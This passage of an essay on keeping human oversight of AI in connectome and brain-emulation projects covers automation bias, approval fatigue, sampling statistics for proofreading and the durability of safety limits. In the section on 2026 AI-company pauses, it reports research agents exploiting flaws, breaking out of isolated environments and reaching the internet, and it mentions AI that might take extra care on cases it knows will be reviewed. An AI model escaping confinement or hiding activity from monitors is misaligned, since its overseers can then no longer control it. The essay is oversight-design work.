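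### How reviewers come to miss errors

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they have evidence against it, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the most experienced group graded 45.5% correctly and the least experienced 19.8%.

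The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that these figures don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A real tracing tool would also make mistakes less often, though that could lead proofreaders to trust it more.

A tool can also mislead people by not flagging anything. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly marked a case as normal. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. Proofreaders could easily miss errors in the same way when the software has marked a neuron as complete.

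AI errors can still mislead people who have been trained to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included this training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

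People also stop paying close attention when they click "approve" too often, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue." Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

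Anthropic published these results to explain why an automatic filter, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of the requests. The testers also worked in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. A scientist responsible for an irreplaceable brain would probably be more careful, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary, and it argues against rules requiring human approval of every action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software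 development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interruptions small.

Monitoring works well when people can stop an action and repair the damage. They usually can in software, and Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from outside customers as irreversible. Stopping doesn't help once the fixative is in the brain, so a lab needs human approval before that step, even if monitoring is enough for the rest of the pipeline.

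### When output grows faster than review

Even attentive reviewers can have too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

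| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage. A connectome project would have even less warning, because a false join can go unnoticed in a map for years, whereas users soon notice a program that crashes.

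This was one company that pushed AI unusually hard. The trend in open-source AI projects is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people usually reviewed a smaller share of changes that showed signs of AI use than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of changes, including those with no sign of AI use.

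### What a reviewer should receive

A reviewer who gets only a summary and a button can do little except trust the summary. The pack for each gate should contain:

- raw examples, which a fixed program picks at random after the output is final, so that the AI can neither choose its best work nor take extra care over the cases people will see;
- known errors that somebody has planted among those examples;
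- the strongest evidence against passing, from a person whose job is to find it;
- the pass mark as people wrote it before the work began, with any later changes.

For the gate before the final test, the pack might show predicted and recorded activity for 40 randomly chosen neurons, with a few of the predictions coming from a deliberately damaged copy of the model. The evidence against passing might be the region where the model predicts the effects of perturbations worst, or a simpler model that scores nearly as well.

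The reviewer should judge the raw examples before seeing the AI's verdict on them. Adding the AI's explanation is a poor substitute. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A proofreader is therefore better off with the original image and the two segments marked on it than with the AI's written argument that they belong together.

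Anyone who signs an approval should also write a sentence or two explaining why the output passes despite the strongest evidence against it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the signer thought it through or approved it by reflex.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The simplest remedy is fewer approval gates. Claude Code's users approved almost every command, but Anthropic reports that they rejected 39% of the plans the tool presented. This suggests that people review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

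Rotating reviewers should help with tiredness, and the testers did worse as a session went on, which is a reason to keep sessions short. These measures won't be enough on their own, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

People also miss errors because they overlook things they rarely see, and planted errors address this problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 displays and gave feedback after each one. False alarms stayed rare. Becker and colleagues report that several other remedies failed in earlier studies, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they haven't looked at.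 Studies have had mixed results on whether a second reader helps.

In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting only false joins may therefore do little to help proofreaders notice missing branches. A lab should plant every kind of error it cares about, at several levels of difficulty.

Airports test their screeners by projecting images of guns and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, write that many countries require this and that it identifies screeners who miss too much. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective. A connectome project can test its reviewers with realistic errors by restoring ones that proofreaders corrected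 earlier. A fixed program should keep the list of planted errors and remove every one before a batch enters the map.

Another AI's opinion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of which contained errors. Some of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating of each piece of advice, averaged from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A lab could use such ratings to direct reviewers' attention, but if all the models made the same mistake, a green rating would make reviewers less likely to notice it.

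### What a clean sample proves

Suppose proofreaders check n random edits from a batch and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The lab can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

After 3,000 edits without an error, the limit on the error rate is 0.1%, which still allows 100,000 wrong edits in a batch of 100 million. But this limit may be stricter than necessary for tiny fragments. Autoproof's automatic joins in the male fly, with an expected error rate just under 3%, would have failed it.

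The lab has to fix the sample size in advance. If it draws a new sample whenever it finds an error, a bad batch will eventually pass. With a true error rate of 0.1%, one sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no errors, but five such samples have a 23% chance of including at least one without errors. A lab that wants to allow for one error can plan on 4,750 checks from the start. If it finds no more than one error, the upper limit on the error rate is still 0.1%.

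The rule also assumes that the proofreaders notice every error in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless somebody looked for them thoroughly. A lab can correct for missed errors by planting some of its own. If proofreaders catch a share d of the planted errors, the limit becomes 3/(nd). If they catch 80%, 3,000 clean edits support a limit of 0.125%. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and caught 13.6%, the limit would be about 0.74%, or more than 700,000 wrong edits in the batch. This correction works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

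Random checks are almost useless for finding rare, serious errors. If 200 of the 100 million edits each wrongly joined two large neurons, a random sample of 3,000 edits would have only a 0.6% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, proofreaders would have to check 1.5 million edits, which would take about 17 person-years at FlyWire's average of 80 seconds per edit.

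Checking every join between large segments takes much less work, and the limits on proofreading already require it. If there are 20,000 of these joins, one person could check them all in about 11 weeks. The lab should also check edits next to missing sections.

The same figures show how much AI output a lab can handle. Three proofreaders who each judge 200 edits a day get through 3,000 in a working week, enough to approve one batch. If the tool becomes twice as fast, the lab will be tempted to double the batch from one million edits to two million. The sample and the 0.1% limit would stay the same, but they would allow 2,000 wrong edits instead of 1,000. The lab should cap the batch size and leave the tool idle until the proofreaders catch up. Similarly, He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without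 human review.

### How to change an objective

Objectives sometimes turn out to be wrong, so a project needs a way to change them. But anyone who can change an objective can also do so to make a failing model pass. Each change should therefore go through four steps, and the old objective stays in force until all four are complete.

1. Somebody writes a request that explains what is wrong with the current objective, gives the new one, and lists the results they have already seen. An agent may suggest the change, but a person has to make the request and answer for it.
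2. A fixed program reruns the old tests. It scores all earlier models under both objectives, including rejected models and copies with planted faults.
3. A second person, who isn't responsible for the model's score, looks at both rankings and signs or refuses.
4. The new objective gets a version number and applies from the next search.

In the earlier example of two fish models, B beat A when λ, the weight on perturbation errors, was 1. Suppose the modellers ask to reduce λ to 0.1 because the perturbation data are noisy, which may be true. Rerunning the comparison would give A an error score of 0.71 and B 0.75, so A would win. The second person would see that the change favours the model that is worse at predicting perturbations, and could ask for cleaner data instead.

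The procedure should cover changes to the scoring formula, pass marks and rules for excluding data, even changes that make a rule stricter. If the objective changes after anyone has seen the results of the final test, the lab can't use those results to pass the model under the new objective and would have to test it again on new data.

### Before running a model that might suffer

Running a computer model that can suffer would need human approval, because deleting the results doesn't undo the suffering. Other models normally wouldn't need it, since people can stop them at any moment and restart them from a saved copy. In 2014, Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly.

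A project needs a written rule for when this approval is required, because people who are keen to run their model may not notice that they need it. One option is to require approval for any vertebrate model that meets the minimum standard for an emulation. A cautious lab could also include fly models. Models of single circuits wouldn't need approval.

The request should state what the model will experience, such as injury, hunger or a predator, if it can experience anything. It should also state whether researchers could answer the same question with a model of only part of the brain, and give the total running time across all copies. A search that runs 1,000 versions for ten simulated minutes each adds up to almost seven days of simulated life, and some of those versions will be badly damaged brains. Two people should sign the request and agree on when to stop the run. One of them should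 be a member of an animal ethics committee who doesn't work for the project. If nobody answers the request, the model stays switched off, since leaving it off harms nothing.

Nobody knows whether even a perfect copy of a fish would feel anything, but the signers don't have to guess. They can ask whether the run would be justified if the model could suffer as much as the living fish, just as ethics committees already ask whether experiments on the fish itself are justified. Ten minutes of simulated swimming would pass easily, but hours of simulated injury would need a very good reason.

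The gate applies only to the project that adopts it. Once a lab publishes a runnable model, outsiders can make as many copies as they like and use them however they want. The same two people should therefore decide whether the lab releases a working model or only its results.

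## Which limits would survive pressure for speed

When a project is running late, people look for something to cut, and a limit on AI is an easy choice if it seems to be causing the delay. The limits most likely to last are those that slow the project only a little. How much a limit slows the project depends on how long it takes and where it falls in the schedule.

### What each limit costs in time

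The Wellcome plan for a mouse connectome, as Asimov Press describes it, has 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Waiting two weeks for a signature before the cutting starts would add less than 1% to that time. Human approval of every proofreading edit would take far longer. Even if better tracing software reduced the edits for a mouse brain from 47 billion to 470 million, approving them at ten seconds each would take about 650 person-years, or six and a half years for 100 people.

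Only some of that time delays the result. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. Any other task has slack, which is the time it can lose without delaying the project. If a limit adds a months to a task with s months of slack, the project finishes a − s months later when a is greater than s, and otherwise the finish date doesn't change.

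In a hypothetical mouse project, imaging takes 60 months. Proofreaders have 40 months of work and start on the first images while imaging continues, so they have 20 months of slack. Another team spends 24 months perturbing other mice, and nobody needs its results until fitting begins in month 60, so it has 36 months of slack. Fitting takes six months and the final test takes three, so the whole project takes 69 months.

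| Limit | Time it adds | Slack | Delay to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature before cutting | half a month | none | half a month |
| Ethics approval for new kinds of perturbation | 3 months | 36 months | none |
| Checks on samples of proofreading edits | 1 month | 20 months | none |
| Human approval of every edit | 78 months | 20 months | 58 months |
| Four changes to the fitting objective, with a week's review each | 1 month | none | 1 month |
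| A final test at another laboratory | 1 month | none | 1 month |

These delays change when a stage speeds up. If faster microscopes finished in 30 months, proofreading would become the slowest stage, and the sample checks would delay the result by a month. The lab should redo this calculation whenever it gets a faster tool, because a limit that previously added no delay may start to look like the obstacle.

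### If general AI comes first

Some people who have studied the timing expect general AI to arrive well before human emulation. Writing in Asimov Press, Schons optimistically estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, but he thinks the human one could easily take another 20 to 50 years. An AI that could do most research by itself might trace neurons, correct the map and write the modelling software in days.

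The tissue would still have to soak, swell and be scanned under a microscope. Supporters of this forecast estimate that chemically preparing a human brain would take at least several weeks. Scanning it within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 technicians, and scanning it in three months would require roughly four times as many of each. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. A careful project would also test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. Even with very capable AI, the forecast's supporters expect all this to take six months at best, and more likely over a year.

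If they are right, the pressure for speed will be strongest against limits on the software stages. Once AI can trace and proofread a brain in a week, a month of human checks would take up four-fifths of the stage. Limits on the physical stages would still add fairly little time, although a two-week delay that is under 1% of a five-year project is about 8% of a six-month one. A lab can also meet some of these limits while other work continues, for instance by running practice brains through the protocol while the microscopes are still being built.

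The pressure would probably be greatest if governments had halted AI development and wanted emulations of trusted people before the halt broke down. A simple model shows what a delay would cost:

1. Suppose the halt has the same chance of collapsing in every month, at a rate h, and the emulation takes T months. The chance that the halt lasts long enough is e^(−hT).
2. If limits add d months, that chance becomes e^(−h(T + d)).
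3. The difference between the two is the price of the limits. For a short delay it is at most about d/(eT), whatever the value of h.

With T = 12, a two-week delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by at most 1.5 percentage points, and a six-month delay by at most 15. The two-week maximum applies to a project that had about a 38% chance without the delay, so it loses about 4% of that chance. Even then, an approval gate before cutting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of ruining the brain by more than about four percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for a method with few practice runs, but not for one that has already worked on hundreds of brains.

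One reason to doubt the forecast is that Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish is possible within three to eight years, which may be before general AI. In that case, people would still be doing much of the work, and the pressure to move fast would come from grants, rivals and publication dates.

The software stages may also stay slow, because even a very capable AI would have too little data for fitting. The shortage is worst for learning, because the methods that show single synapses in full detail destroy the tissue, so they can't follow a synapse as it changes over days. The physical stages could speed up instead, as SmartEM's faster scanning suggests. Schons expects AI to bring extraordinary gains in some places, but he doubts that they will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps.

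The pressure for speed may never come. Supporters of the forecast estimate that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour to run. If general AI could do the same work for far less money, few customers would be in a hurry for an emulation. The forecast is more reliable about which stages will face pressure than about when, since software is already speeding up tracing faster than anyone is speeding up fixation.

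### Two space shuttles and an airliner

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). Cold stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster concluded that Thiokol's managers did this to accommodate a major customer. NASA had put a formal launch constraint on the joint in 1985, but then waived it for every flight that followed.

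Seventeen years later, a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage from orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia investigators found that the shuttle programme was under pressure to meet a February 2004 date for a section of the space station, and that its safety staff depended on the programme for funding. They recommended an independent technical authority with its own money and no responsibility for the schedule.

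The safeguards that failed in both cases depended on somebody saying no to the people who set the schedule. One change that lasted after Challenger was NASA's redesign of the booster joint, which added an extra ring, a metal lip to hold the parts together, and heaters. A manager couldn't waive the redesign the evening before a launch, as one could a rule, because it was already built into the rocket. The joint didn't fail on any of the 110 later flights, including Columbia's last.

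The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's own aircraft on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans and eventually 79 of 91, according to the transport department's inspector general. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the certifying employees who answered reported undue pressure.

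Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control program more power to push the nose down, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The program could act on data from a single faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. Governments' power to ground the aircraft did survive, though regulators used it widely only after the second crash. The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, at great cost to Boeing.

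### AI companies' pauses in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive argues that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

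Keeping the promise would have stopped the company's main work for an unknown time while its rivals carried on, and nobody outside could enforce it. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies more on risk reports and external review, neither of which requires the company to stop training.

OpenAI stopped training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. In security tests, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape, and they found unknown software flaws, broke out of their isolated environments and reached the internet. OpenAI says that it fixed the flaws, and that the agents found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

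The confinement had failed, but OpenAI's decision to stop training held for 11 days, probably because it was prompted by a specific failure and ended with a specific list of repairs. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That restriction can outlast the pause because training can continue under it. Outsiders played little visible part in the decision to resume. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems in late October, about three weeks after training restarted.

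Anthropic then delayed a training run, though no promise required it to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if safety work fell behind.

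Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends that every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei's remedy, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is legislation that would bind every frontier company.

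*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that outsiders can't verify either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The post accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was still in force at the end of November 2026, so nobody could yet know whether the January date would hold.

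### What durable limits have in common

These cases suggest five features that help a limit last.

- **It is cheap.** OpenAI's pause took 11 days. Anthropic's old promise could have cost it any amount of time.
- **It is part of the equipment.** The redesigned booster joint worked on every launch, whoever was in charge.
- **The scientists want it for their own reasons.** A researcher who has spent months recording a fish doesn't want a faulty knife to ruin the brain.
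- **Outsiders can see whether people obey it.** A second laboratory that holds the test recordings knows whether anyone has opened them.
- **A law or a funder backs it.** Boeing couldn't decide for itself when the MAX would fly again.

None of these is enough alone. The law backed Boeing's certification process, but the people doing the work still had reason to fear their managers. The evidence overrepresents failures, because safeguards that work don't prompt inquiries the way disasters do. Aircraft and AI companies also have far more money at stake than a fish laboratory does. The cases are therefore better evidence of how limits fail than of how often they do.

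### Outside rules that already apply

The strongest existing rules protect living animals. Under European Union law, a project that uses vertebrates needs approval from a public authority, which normally has 40 working days to decide on a complete application and can take 15 more. The law covers zebrafish larvae from about five days old. A change to the project that could harm the animals' welfare needs new approval, so the approval gate for new kinds of perturbation already has some legal force.

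The US Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover fish or laboratory-bred mice. Much of their protection comes instead from a condition of federal health-research funding, which requires institutions to have a committee approve work on any live vertebrate. The institution's own officials can't overrule a refusal. Emulation projects could copy that rule so that a director in a hurry can't approve work the committee has rejected.

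In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 generally requires consent for research on tissue from people who have died, and a licence to store it. These rules protect the donor's wishes but don't limit how an AI cuts, scans or traces the tissue.

The EU's AI Act adds little, because it exempts AI systems and models that are developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A lab's own tracing network or fitting program would usually qualify. A general-purpose model sold to many customers would not, so its provider would still have duties under the Act even if a lab used the model only for science. A company that sold an emulation for medical diagnosis would also lose the exemption. California's and New York's frontier AI laws are aimed at companies that develop the largest models, not at laboratories that use them.

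Funders can impose some limits that the law does not. The US National Institutes of Health has required data-management plans from most new grant applicants since 2023. A funder of emulation research could make the no-deletion rule part of such a plan and withhold the last payment until another laboratory has run the final test.

### Ranking the limits

The table ranks the limits from most to least likely to survive pressure for speed. The ranking is a judgement based on the five features, and nobody has tested it on an emulation project. Confidence refers to each limit's place in the ranking.

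| Stage and limit | Why it might last or fail | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording: light and energy caps in a separate controller | No delay once installed. The scientists need a healthy animal, and animal law supports the caps for vertebrates. | high |
| Aligning and storing images: no AI account can change or delete raw data | One setup protects years of work. Storage bills could weaken it for a mouse or human brain. | high for a fish, medium for a mouse |
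| Recording: approval for new kinds of perturbation | Law or funders already require some of it for fish and mice, but not for flies or worms. | high for vertebrates, low for others |
| Cutting: a locked protocol and a person who can stop the machine | The wait is short and a failure is expensive for everyone. A late project may still cut the number of practice brains. | medium to high |
| Testing: sealed recordings at another laboratory | It takes little time and outsiders can see a breach. A company that wants publicity may announce its results without the test. | medium |
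| Fitting: fixed wiring and a locked scoring program | The program enforces both, but the people who want a better score may control the program. | medium |
| Running the pipeline: a script that stops when a check fails | Each stop is visible and annoying, so people will be tempted to give an agent more permissions. | medium to low |
| Proofreading: sampled checks and a cap on batch size | The checks are cheap, but the cap leaves fast software idle while people catch up. | medium to low |
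| Proofreading: a person reviews every join between large segments | The work grows with the output, and approval fatigue can make the reviews useless before anyone abolishes them. | low |
| Running the model: approval before any run that might cause suffering | It takes little time, but no animal law clearly covers software, outsiders can't see the runs, and the scientists gain nothing from it. | low |

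Some of the limits at the bottom of the table are important, so a lab should strengthen them. For proofreading, the lab could publish the measured error rate with every version of the map, and the funder could pay for accurately mapped tissue instead of total volume. Proofreaders would then have a reason to defend the checks when their manager wants to skip them.

For the fitting stage, the lab could deposit the scoring program and the wiring rules with the outside tester before the search begins. The lab could still change its own copy, but the tester would notice. Similarly, automatic logs of every whole-brain run could help an ethics board notice breaches involving models that might suffer. These measures wouldn't stop a determined lab, but they would make a breach harder to hide.

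The economic pressure to turn tools into agents could change this ranking. If an agent saved a lab a year of proofreading, even a minor restriction on it would start to seem too burdensome, because people would compare the project's progress with what an unrestricted agent could achieve. The top four limits are less exposed to this pressure, since they mostly protect an animal, a block of tissue or a stored copy that working faster cannot replace.

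### The cost of waiting

People who want faster progress can fairly reply that delays harm patients. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still argues for slowing AI down, but others could draw the opposite conclusion from such a loss. If a mouse emulation eventually led to treatments that saved 10,000 lives a year, a two-week delay would lead to about 380 more deaths, and the 58-month delay from approving every edit would lead to about 48,000.

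This is a strong argument against approving every edit, but a weak one against a gate before cutting, because a ruined brain also causes delay. If a failure means repeating a five-year scan, a two-week gate saves time on average as long as it lowers the chance of failure by more than about one percentage point. Errors can also harm patients, for example if doctors trust a model that wrongly predicts that a drug is safe.

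People are also tempted to bypass rigid limits. NASA formally kept its launch constraint but waived it flight after flight, which was arguably worse than having none, because the paperwork made it look as if somebody was dealing with the problem. A strict rule can also be wrong. If a pump fails during fixation and the locked protocol doesn't cover it, a technician who follows the protocol exactly may lose the brain.

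A lab should therefore allow exceptions but make them hard to repeat. Each exception needs a written reason, a second signature from someone who isn't responsible for the schedule, and an expiry date. In an emergency, the technician can act first and get the signature the same day. If people waive the same limit three times, work on that stage should stop until they fix the cause or openly change the rule. The outside tester should receive the list of exceptions along with the model.
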